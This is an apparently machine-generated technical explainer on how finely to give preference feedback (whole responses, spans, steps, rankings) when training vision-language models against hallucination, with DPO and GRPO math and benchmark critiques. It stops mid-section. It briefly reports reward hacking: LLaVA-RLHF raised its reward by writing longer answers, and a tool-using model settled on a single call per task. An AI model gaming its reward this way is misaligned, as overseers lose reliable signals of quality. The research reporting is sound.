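# Whole responses, spans, steps or rankings: how finely to give feedback when training vision-language and video-language models

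## How image and video models learn from preferences, and where granularity enters

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about film clips. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic design, in which a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, a language model writes the answer, and a connecting network translates between the two. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text. They then align the two on captioned images and fine-tune the result on instructions paired with good answers. Newer designs feed pictures and words into one shared network from the start. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), developers also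 follow supervised fine-tuning with a round of learning from rewards or preferences in these newer designs.

In this field, the main reason for that extra round is hallucination, meaning a statement in the output that the image or video does not support. Hallucinations tend to sound plausible because they follow patterns in the training data. Li and colleagues found that roughly half the objects invented by four early models came from the ten most common kinds of object in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object labelled. Models also get positions and numbers wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct a model's responses to about 1,400 prompts, and 41% of the corrections were for wrong objects, 20% for wrong positions and 17% for wrong numbers.

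Supervised training deals badly with this because it shows the model what to write but not what to avoid. Some of the example answers also contain hallucinations, since other language models wrote them. Preference training also teaches the model what to avoid. A labeller, either a person or another AI model, compares outputs with each other or checks them against the picture, and training then makes the better outputs more likely and the worse ones less likely.

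### One description, four kinds of feedback

Take a photograph of a kitchen, and suppose a model describes it like this:

> A woman stands at a kitchen counter slicing a loaf of bread, a blue kettle stands to her left, a cat sleeps in the corner, two cups sit by the sink, and daylight fills the room.

There is no cat. The other five clauses are right.

Under pair-level feedback, the labeller compares this description with another of the same photograph and records which is better. If the other description leaves out the cat and is otherwise as good, the labeller prefers it. The label contains only that choice, with no mention of the cat.

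A labeller giving span-level feedback marks specific words in the response. For example, they flag the clause "a cat sleeps in the corner" as unsupported and may add a correction.

Step-level feedback suits chains of reasoning, where one statement depends on another. A labeller could treat the six clauses as steps and record five passes and one fail, but the format is more useful when someone asks how many living creatures are in the room and the model reasons: there is a woman, there is a cat, so there are two. The first step is right and the second is wrong. The third adds correctly but depends on the false second step, so the labeller needs a rule for handling it.

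For listwise feedback, the labeller ranks several descriptions. For example, four descriptions might contain zero, one, one and two invented objects. The kitchen description, whose only invented object is the cat, ranks in the middle. The ranking compares it with three other descriptions, where a pair would compare it with only one, but still doesn't identify the cat as the error.

The two finer kinds of feedback came from work on text-only models. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark faulty spans of an answer by type of error, then trained separate reward models on the marks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people grade each step of model-written math solutions. A reward model trained on those grades picked out correct solutions better than one trained on final answers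 alone.

### From a preference to a loss

How a label changes the model depends on the training method. The most common method for preference pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

Write $x$ for the prompt (with its image), $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Assume that some hidden reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good a response is, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

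$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The older recipe fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a frozen starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That penalised problem has an exact solution:

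$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales them up where the reward is high. The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every response anyone could write, so in practice it is far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

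$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now comes the useful accident. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, and both members of a pair answer the same prompt. Subtract one reward from the other and $Z(x)$ disappears. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $d(y)$ for the log-ratio, which is how far the model has moved the log-probability of a response away from the reference model's:

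$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

That leaves a loss with nothing unknown in it, which training averages over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

No separate reward model remains. The log-ratio to the reference model plays that part.

Granularity enters through the log-probability of a response. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of a whole response is a sum over them:

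$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

So the implied reward is also an unweighted sum, with one term per token. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive has a single weight for each pair, which is larger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The same weight multiplies the terms that raise the probability of each token in the preferred response and those that lower the probability of each token in the rejected one.

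How badly this blurs the signal depends on the pair, and a well-built pair can partly substitute for a span label. If the kitchen description is paired with a free rewrite, training lowers the probability of "bread" and "kettle", which are correct, along with "cat". If it is paired with the same text minus the cat clause, the first three clauses and their contexts are identical in both responses, so their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly. The remaining gradient comes from the point where one text continues with "a cat" and the other with "two cups", and from the closing clauses, which cancel only in part because the words before them differ.

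The other method that matters here is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a text model to do mathematics. The model samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that work), a reward model or a rule scores each of them, and the score of response $i$ becomes an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ of response } i$$

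A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The subscript $t$ appears only on the left side of the equation, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. The full objective does treat tokens separately in other respects, by limiting how far each token's probability may move in one update and adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

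If each of the four kitchen descriptions loses one point per invented object, their scores are 0, −1, −1 and −2. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The description with the cat has an advantage of 0, so its reward makes none of its words more or less likely, including the invented cat. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages on prompts where nearly all responses are right, or nearly all are wrong, because their scores have a small spread.

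*DeepSeekMath* also includes a step-level version. A process reward model scores each reasoning step and gives a reward at the end of it, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onward. This version did better than the response-level one on the two benchmarks used to compare them. Because the sum includes later rewards, a penalty for one step also affects the steps before it. If the six kitchen clauses were steps, the penalty for the cat would fall on the fourth clause and the three correct clauses before it, but not on the two after it. The reason for this is that earlier choices may have led to the mistake, which is often true in a proof but less obviously true in a list of things in a kitchen.

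### Three units under one word

"Granularity" therefore covers three separate choices, which need not match: the unit the labeller judges, the unit the stored label describes, and the unit the training loss acts on.

In *RLAIF-V*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), an AI labeller checks each claim in a response separately, and the response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO pair. The labeller judges single claims, but the stored label and the loss apply to whole responses. For the kitchen description, the labeller would reject "there is a cat" and count one rejected claim. The other response has no rejected claims, so it would be preferred. The training data doesn't record which claim was rejected, so the loss can't use the error's location.

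*RLHF-V* keeps the location of each correction from annotation through training. People correct spans, the dataset stores which words they changed, and a modified DPO loss gives those words five times the weight of the rest. But anyone can train on the same corrected pairs with plain DPO, which makes the loss coarse even though the judgements and the record are fine-grained. Rankings can also discard detail that annotators recorded. Under the instructions for *MM-RLHF* (2025), a human-labelled dataset, annotators score each response on faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics before ranking all the responses. Someone who keeps only the ranking cannot tell whether a response lost for describing a cat that isn't in the image or for being unhelpful.

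Detailed feedback is easy to convert into coarser feedback, for example by adding up claim verdicts into a preference or splitting a ranking into pairs. The reverse is harder, because going from "the second response is better" to "the cat is wrong" requires either checking the picture again or guessing which words made the first response worse.

This makes results in the field harder to interpret. When researchers report that fine-grained feedback beat coarse feedback, the gain may come from more accurate judgements, from pairs that differ in fewer words, or from a loss that concentrates on the right tokens. An experiment can separate these only if it changes one and holds the others constant.

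### What the benchmarks count

The tests of hallucination differ in what they count, and some reward a model for saying less. The oldest in common use is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It matches the words of a caption, through a list of synonyms, to COCO's 80 kinds of object and checks them against the image's labels and human captions. It yields two rates:

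$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In the kitchen description, COCO's list covers the woman, the cat, the cups and the sink, so CHAIR$_i$ is one in four. The list does not include bread or kettles. The score would be the same if the model had also invented the kettle or got its colour wrong.

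CHAIR also does not measure omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues left them out because a caption is a summary and is not expected to name everything in view. This gap matters more for models that write paragraphs. Li and colleagues gave the same models two similar instructions, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". The share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object rose from 33% to 63% as the captions grew longer. InstructBLIP stayed below 4% under both instructions, with captions of about eight words. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports CHAIR together with recall, the share of the labelled objects that a caption mentions.

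Object HalBench applies the same kind of count to long descriptions. Yu and colleagues' version for *RLHF-V* uses eight wordings of a request for a detailed description. It reports a response-level rate (the share of responses with at least one invented object) and a mention-level rate (the share of object mentions that are invented). It also relies on COCO's object list and doesn't measure omissions.

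*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures coverage, the share of what is in the image that a description mentions. Annotators listed the visible objects in 1,004 images, including those in the background. Besides a CHAIR rate, the benchmark reports the share of responses with any hallucination (Hal), the share of listed objects that the response mentions (Cover), and the rate at which the response names objects that annotators expected models to hallucinate (Cog). Suppose the list for the kitchen has ten objects: the woman, counter, bread, kettle, cups and sink, plus a knife, a towel, a fruit bowl and the floor. Three versions of the description then score as follows.

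| Version | Invented objects among those mentioned | Any hallucination? | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six clauses | 1 of 7 | yes | 6 of 10 |
| Cat clause removed | 0 of 6 | no | 6 of 10 |
| First two clauses only | 0 of 3 | no | 3 of 10 |

The last two versions both have perfect hallucination scores and differ only on Cover. In the original AMBER results, GPT-4V mentioned 67% of the listed objects and Qwen-VL mentioned 49%. A smaller share of GPT-4V's object mentions were invented (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its responses contained a hallucination (31% against 24%), so which model hallucinates less depends on the metric.

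AMBER also has gaps. Its scoring ignores any noun that is not on the benchmark's overall object list, so it misses invented objects unusual enough to be left off that list. It tests attributes and relations between objects only in a separate set of yes-or-no questions. Some papers, including *RLAIF-V*, report only the yes-or-no results, which don't measure coverage.

Li and colleagues introduced POPE because CHAIR was so sensitive to wording and length. POPE consists entirely of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a cat in the image?" Half the questions concern objects that are present, and the rest concern absent objects chosen at random, because they are common in the dataset, or because they often appear alongside objects in the image. This makes scoring simple and removes the effect of response length. However, a model can correctly answer that there is no cat in an image and still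 mention one in a long description.

POPE's labels are the weaker point. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-annotated the images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. On the corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 by average F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell to tenth. Many models already score above 90% on both kinds of question, which leaves little room for improvement. Researchers still use POPE, as *PEAR* (2026) did in October 2026. In November, *SpecLook* (2026), a method for choosing which part of an image to inspect, rechecked 234 of its quick answers that POPE's labels counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right and 41 were removed as ambiguous, so about three quarters of the apparent errors were not clear errors.

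MMHal-Bench, introduced in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), has 96 image-question pairs with open questions in ordinary language. GPT-4 grades the answers from text alone, using the names of objects in the image and a human-written answer instead of the image itself. The paper judged these grades reasonable, but *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) checked some of them manually and disagreed in about 20% of cases, in both directions. It switched to a grader that could take the image as well. *RLHF-V* also replaced GPT-4 with people for detecting hallucinations on this benchmark.

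They built MHumanEval for the same purpose. Human annotators mark the hallucinated segments in a model's responses and note the type of error, which makes its judgment of each item the most trustworthy among these tests. But it has only 146 items, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, so a difference of two percentage points is about three responses. With a hallucination rate near one half, the 95% margin of error on a single score is about plus or minus eight points.

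Researchers add general tests to check that making a model more careful has not made it less capable. MMStar, from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), has 1,500 multiple-choice questions selected because answering them requires the picture. Many existing questions do not require it. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) notes that a text-only model can solve more than half of ScienceQA, one of the sets MMStar draws on. The usual counterpart for video is Video-MME, by Fu and colleagues (2024), with 2,700 multiple-choice questions on 900 videos that last from a few seconds to an hour. Neither test has the model write a description, so its scores on both could rise or fall without any change in how often it describes objects that are not there.

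## The case for comparing whole responses

Comparing two whole responses is the easiest kind of feedback to give, because the labeller only has to choose the better one, without finding an error, naming it or marking where it starts and ends. The same comparison makes sense for a caption, a chart, a medical scan or a geometry problem, and DPO needs no other feedback.

Some faults also can't be traced to particular words in a response. Suppose someone shows a model the kitchen photograph and asks whether a toddler would be safe there. The model describes the bread, the kettle and the daylight but leaves out the knife on the counter. Every word is correct, so a labeller who marks wrong words has nothing to mark. But a labeller who compares this response with one that mentions the knife can easily see that it is worse. Labellers who compare whole responses can also penalise a confusing order,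 an answer to a different question, or a failure to refuse a harmful request.

Comparing whole responses is simple, but the labeller has to weigh everything at once and may do it badly. The training method also has to infer which words mattered. Early projects ran into the labelling problem almost immediately.

### Human comparisons, then GPT-4V ratings

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* introduced LLaVA-RLHF, which it describes as the first large multimodal model trained on human preferences with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers made 10,000 comparisons for $3,000, or 30 cents each. They were told to prioritize honesty by choosing the response with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if the two tied.

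The team then trained a reward model that takes the image, the prompt and a response and outputs one number for the whole response. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the preference probability that DPO is based on. They used that number as the reward for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, on about 72,000 further prompts, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

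The plain version of this recipe produced answers that were rated higher but were no more accurate. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 86.3 to 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates general quality, but stayed at 1.8 on MMHal-Bench. The model had learned to get a higher reward by writing longer responses, and the reward model sometimes failed to detect the hallucinations in them. This is unsurprising, since the reward model was initially a copy of a model that hallucinated.

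The team then gave the reward model more information about each image, in the form of five human-written captions or, for some question types, written explanations of the answer. They also penalised length, as well as wrong answers to questions with a known answer. With the same human comparisons as before, scores rose to 2.1 on MMHal-Bench and 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench. General ability hardly suffered. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, the 7B model fell from 52.1 to 51.4 and a 13B model rose from 57.5 to 60.1. So the comparisons were usable, and the problem was that the original reward model could not reliably check a response against the picture.

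Human labels cost 30 cents a comparison, which also limits how large a dataset can get. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, to label responses to 80,000 prompts. Four models drawn from a pool of 12 responded to each prompt, and GPT-4V rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The team paired the responses to each prompt and preferred the one with the higher average rating, dropping ties, so each prompt gave up to six pairs. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later version of the dataset, reported 82,400 prompts, 399,400 pairs and a labelling cost of $0.004 per prompt, which works out to less than a tenth of a cent per pair.

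Averaging the scores is the crude part of this design. Suppose GPT-4V gives the kitchen description with the invented cat 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and gives a shorter description without the cat 3, 5 and 5. Both average 4.33, so the pair is dropped from the dataset. If the shorter description had scored 2 for helpfulness, the one with the cat would have been preferred.

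Even so, DPO on these pairs improved Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, on nearly everything the team measured. The resulting model, Silkie, raised the score on MM-Vet, a test of combined skills, from 45.7 to 49.9, and on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, from 40.0 to 42.5. The MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02, a small change on 96 questions. Answers on that test grew from 22 words to 27, so the gain did not come from saying less.

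GPT-4V's ratings contributed to this result. Li, Xie and colleagues also tried two rules that need no ratings. Always preferring the longest response lowered the MMHal-Bench score to 2.59, and always preferring GPT-4V's own response lowered it to 2.81.

The best argument for this kind of data is its breadth. Li, Xie and colleagues trained one model on the 1,400 human-corrected examples of *RLHF-V* and another on 1,400 of their own GPT-4V pairs. The human corrections improved scores on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test, but lowered them on two general tests, MM-Vet and the reasoning half of MME. The GPT-4V pairs improved scores on MM-Vet and the perception half of MME and left MMHal-Bench roughly unchanged. The team attributes the losses to the narrow scope of the human data, which deals only with hallucination.

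Refusals are an even better example of this breadth, because whether to refuse is a decision about the whole response. After DPO on only the safety prompts, the model's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) rose from 2.14 to 5.31, and its perception score on MME did not fall.

But the paired responses in this dataset differ in much more than quality. In the first version, GPT-4V's own responses scored 4.70 on average, the next-best model's 3.98 and the worst model's 2.34, so the preferred response often came from a stronger model than the rejected one and had that model's length, layout and phrasing. DPO makes those features more likely, along with whatever made the response better.

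### RLAIF-V: checking claims, training on pairs

The strongest evidence for pair-level training comes from *RLAIF-V*. Yu and colleagues tackled both problems by controlling where the responses came from and making the labeller's job easier.

The model in training generates all the candidate responses to a prompt, changing only the random seed between them. The preferred and rejected responses are then samples from the same distribution, so neither side has a characteristic style.

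The labelling has three steps:

1. A language model splits each response into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions. The team fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model for this.
2. The same small model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a cat in the corner?" An open vision-language model, the labeller, answers from the image. Its output gives a probability of "yes" and a probability of "no".
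3. The score of the response is minus the number of claims for which "no" was the likelier answer:

$$S(y) = -\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{claims}(y)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\,\big]$$

Any two responses with different scores could form a pair, but the team kept at most two pairs per prompt. A count of errors favours responses that make few claims, so they dropped pairs whose preferred response was too short, until the average difference in length was under one word.

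Some of the labeller's mistakes do no harm under this scheme. If it wrongly rejects the claim about the blue kettle and both responses make it, both counts go up by one and the ranking stays the same. Responses from the same model share many claims, so this should happen fairly often.

The team then trained the model on the pairs with ordinary DPO. As the model changes, its old responses become less typical of its output, so the team repeated the process four times, with 4,000 new prompts and new responses in each round. For the 7B model, this took 48 hours of data collection and six hours of training on eight A100 processors.

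Sampling from one model also goes some way towards solving the second problem, that a pair does not say which words were wrong. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, both log-ratios $d$ are zero, and the factor in front is $\beta/2$ for every pair. The average gradient over the dataset is then:

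$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Over many pairs, the training signal reduces to the average difference between preferred and rejected responses. If mentions of kettles that are in the picture appear equally often in both, and in similar contexts, training raises and lowers their probability by roughly the same amount. Mentions of cats that aren't in the picture appear more often in rejected responses, so training makes them less likely overall. Thousands of pairs together therefore locate the error approximately, even though no single pair does.

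Averaging does not remove traits that tend to occur alongside errors. If descriptions with invented cats also tend to call the room "cosy", training will make "cosy" less likely too. The source of the candidates therefore matters a lot. If one model writes most of the preferred responses and another writes most of the rejected ones, their differences in style will remain after averaging, as the errors do.

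Yu and colleagues tested the method on two models. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on verdicts from a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and trained OmniLMM 12B on its own verdicts about its claims. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Labeller | Object HalBench: responses with an invented object | MHumanEval: responses with any hallucination | MMStar: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | none | 54.5 | 67.1 | 33.3 |
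| LLaVA 1.5 7B after RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5 | 44.5 | 35.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | none | 19.4 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| OmniLMM 12B after RLAIF-V | itself | 4.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | none | 12.6 | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4V | unknown | 13.6 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

The very large drop from 54.5 to 10.5 came from a loss that uses no information about where the errors are. The small model also hallucinated less than its own labeller. That makes sense if answering "Is there a cat?" is easier than writing a long description without inventing a cat. OmniLMM's success with its own verdicts fits this explanation too.

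On MHumanEval, which counts errors of every kind, the 7B model still hallucinated in 44.5% of its responses. The rate fell by about a third, which is well outside the test's margin of error but less than the drop of about four fifths on Object HalBench. The method works best at stopping the model from inventing everyday objects. The change on MMStar is too small to call a gain on 1,500 questions, though the result does make a serious loss of general ability unlikely.

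Training this way also produces a scorer, because the log-ratio to the reference model acts as a reward. Yu and colleagues had the trained 7B model write 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest log-ratio per token. This lowered the Object HalBench score further, from 10.5 to 6.8. They divided by the number of tokens because the plain sum favours short responses. In a test with 64 samples, selecting by the plain sum gave responses 7.7 words shorter than average, while selecting by the per-token score gave responses 3.9 words longer than average.

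### How accurate the pairs were

Yu and colleagues tested whether splitting responses into claims was worth the extra work by comparing it with asking the labeller for one overall score and with using the GPT-4V pairs from VLFeedback. For each method, they asked people whether they agreed with the pairs, then trained a model on the same amount of data.

| How the pairs were made | Human agreement | Object HalBench after training |
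|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6 |
| Claim by claim, with the smaller OmniLMM 12B as labeller | 90.0% | 33.0 |
| One overall score per response | 66.7% | 53.1 |
| GPT-4V ratings (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9 |

These agreement figures are more generous than they look. Yu and colleagues counted a pair as correct if people thought the preferred response was at least as good as the rejected one, so every tie counts as agreement. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties, a coin flip gets all of those right and half of the rest:

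$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

With a third of the pairs tied, that comes to 66.7%, the same as the figure for overall scores, so those labels may have been no better than chance. The training result is consistent with this, since the trained model scored 53.1, only slightly below the untrained model's 54.5.

The samples were probably small as well. The figures 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7% are consistent with 29, 27 and 20 out of 30 pairs. If so, the gap between 96.7% and 90.0% is two pairs. The tie rule may also help explain why people agreed with GPT-4V's pairs 92.3% of the time here but only 76% in the check by Li, Xie and colleagues. In that check, two groups of people also agreed with each other 76% of the time.

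The last column is firmer evidence, and it shows that label accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. The GPT-4V pairs had slightly higher agreement than the pairs from the smaller labeller, but they left more hallucinations. This could be because many different models wrote the responses in the GPT-4V pairs, or because GPT-4V's ratings also rewarded helpfulness and ethics.

How the verdicts were added up also mattered. When Yu and colleagues ranked responses by the share of rejected claims instead of their number, agreement fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and hallucination on Object HalBench after training was 27.1% instead of 13.3%. A response can lower its share of errors by adding correct claims, so two invented objects among 20 claims would beat one among six. Counting errors, however, gives no credit for correct claims, so a response can win by claiming little. The length filter is the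 main protection against this.

### The test on RLHF-V's prompts

Yu and colleagues also ran their method against the human corrections in *RLHF-V*, using the same prompts. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B in three ways and measured the share of responses with an invented object on Object HalBench:

- With the original human-corrected data, the rate was 28.5%.
- With RLAIF-V's pairs, in which the model itself wrote both responses, it was 10.1%.
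- With RLAIF-V's pairs but the human-corrected text as the preferred response, it was 25.7%.

In the third result, using the human-corrected text made training much less effective, even though that text was more accurate than the model's own best attempt. Yu and colleagues suggest that the corrections introduced superficial patterns. Because the preferred and rejected responses now always came from different sources, the model could reduce the loss by imitating a style, as the averaging argument implies.

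They have another explanation for the weak first result. The *RLHF-V* dataset contains no responses by LLaVA 1.5 7B. Most of its examples come from Muffin (38.7%) and the original LLaVA (28.8%), whose errors on MMHal-Bench fall in different categories from those of LLaVA 1.5 7B, so much of the human effort went into correcting mistakes that this model doesn't make.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coarser feedback, because three other things also changed. A model replaced people as the labeller, the responses came from the model being trained instead of other models, and each pair consisted of two separate samples instead of a text and its edited version. Yu and colleagues also found that adding the human corrections to their own data reduced hallucination further.

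*RLAIF-V* checked responses claim by claim, then turned the results into ordinary pairs of whole responses. Training on these pairs removed most invented objects. When the same kind of model judged whole responses in one go, its labels were close to useless. The case for comparing whole responses in the loss is therefore strong, but the case for judging them whole is weak, at least with open labellers of that generation.

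### What large developers report using

In technical reports from 2025 and 2026, developers mostly reward whole responses. This shows that response-level training works at scale, but it is weak evidence about which unit of feedback works best, because developers also choose methods for their cost and for how well they suit very different tasks.

When a task has a checkable answer, the reward usually depends on that answer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a reasoning stage that used about 30,000 prompts whose solutions a rule or program could verify. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) uses rules to score simple answers and a probability-based reward for longer ones.

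*InternVL3.5* (2025) describes two stages. The first trains on about 200,000 response pairs, with DPO as one of three losses. The second samples groups of responses and gives each response one reward, normalised within the group as in GRPO. Its algorithm, GSPO, is even coarser than GRPO. Where GRPO limits how far each token's probability may move in an update, GSPO applies the limit to one ratio for the whole response:

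$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The InternVL team says starting with pairs is practical because several models can reuse the same responses, which spreads the sampling compute across those models. Training on another model's responses can also reduce hallucination. The *RLHF-V* data suited LLaVA 1.5 7B poorly, but Yu and colleagues found that pairs built from OmniLMM's responses reduced hallucination in four other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. InternVL3.5's clearest gains, though, were in reasoning. On HallusionBench, which tests hallucination and visual illusion, its largest model scored 57.3 against GPT-5's 65.2, and the team says this area needs work.

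Developers differ in how they score open-ended tasks, which have no answer to check. In Qwen3-VL's training, a judge model scores each response individually on several qualities, using a reference answer. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model that compares each response with one from a stronger model and turns the comparison into a score. The STEP3 team also checks citations, and a single fabricated link reduces the reward for the entire response to zero. As in *RLAIF-V*, the check finds a particular error, but the penalty applies to the whole response.

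These recipes mostly treat reasoning steps as one factor in scoring the whole response. The verifier in STEP3's training penalises right answers reached through flawed reasoning. When the Qwen team taught a model to use image tools, a judge rewarded coherent reasoning from the tools' output to the answer. In early experiments the model learned to make a single tool call whatever the task, so the team added a third reward for using tools as often as the task required. InternVL3.5 uses a process reward model only to choose among finished answers at test time.

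A reward for a whole response need not act equally on every word, however. STEP3's training uses PPO, which includes a value model: a second network that estimates, at each point in a response, how much reward is still to come. With the settings in the report, and a single reward $R$ at the end, the advantage of token $t$ is:

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value model's estimate of the reward just before the token. Suppose the value model has learned that invented objects lower the reward. In the kitchen description, the estimate is normal until "a cat" and drops right after it. The tokens up to and including "a cat" get a negative advantage, and the later ones get roughly zero. Over many samples, the opening words also begin descriptions without a cat, which earn more than the estimate, so the advantages of those words average out to about zero while the advantage of "a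 cat" stays negative.

In principle, PPO can identify the wrong word from response-level rewards alone if its value model can detect when an object is invented and the reward is accurate. LLaVA-RLHF also had a value model, but its plain version still learned to write longer answers.

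## The case for marking the wrong words

A value model needs many samples before its estimates single out "a cat" as the part of the kitchen description that lowers the reward, but anyone looking at the photograph can point to it at once. People who favour span-level feedback want training to use the location of the error directly, because most of a flawed description is usually right. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026), which adds a span-level term to preference training, notes that the error is often a single entity, number or answer span. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) similarly notes that GRPO's response-level reward acts equally on a small invented portion and on the faithful text around it.

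### Mixed responses and misplaced credit

Suppose one description of the kitchen invents the cat, and another leaves the cat out but puts the kettle on the wrong side of the woman and miscounts the cups. Annotators can reasonably disagree about which is better, and *RLHF-V* reports that they usually do when each response has its own strengths and flaws. Even when they all agree, the response they choose may not contain the right answer. If both responses misread a clock in the picture, preferring one doesn't teach the model the correct time.

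The best data on how annotators handle the two kinds of feedback come from text-only models. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had the same group of workers mark the errors in a single long answer and, as a separate task, compare four answers to the same question, pair by pair. Each task took about six minutes per question, and workers agreed with each other more on the separate kinds of error than on the overall comparisons. A reward model trained on the overall preferences was right about only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, while one trained to tell which of two answers left out less information was right 70.9% of the time.

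But the more accurate reward model also compared whole answers. It was more accurate because each comparison covered a narrower question, not because anyone marked words. Someone could accept this evidence and still collect pairs, with a separate comparison for each quality.

The argument about learning is more specific to spans. Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred and a rejected response as a sum of three parts:

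$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the difference people care about, such as the invented cat. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that happen to be common in the preferred responses but play no part in the judgement. If most preferred descriptions begin "The image depicts", the model can reduce its loss by learning to begin that way. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, such as "a kettle stands to her left" in one response and "on her left is a kettle" in the other. Averaging over many pairs removes the noise but not the bias, so noise mainly raises the number of pairs training needs.

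If a person edits only the wrong words of a response, the rest stays the same, so nearly all of the difference between the two versions is $Y_p$. Some bias can remain, because the replacement words are in the editor's style rather than the model's.

The equation organises the argument, but it can't be used to measure anything because nobody can observe its three parts separately. *RLAIF-V* showed that drawing pairs from a single model, without editing, can also shrink the unwanted parts.

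### M-HalDetect: marks without a correct alternative

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) collected marks of this kind for *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators then labelled the 16,000 descriptions segment by segment, often in units shorter than a sentence. The resulting dataset is called M-HalDetect.

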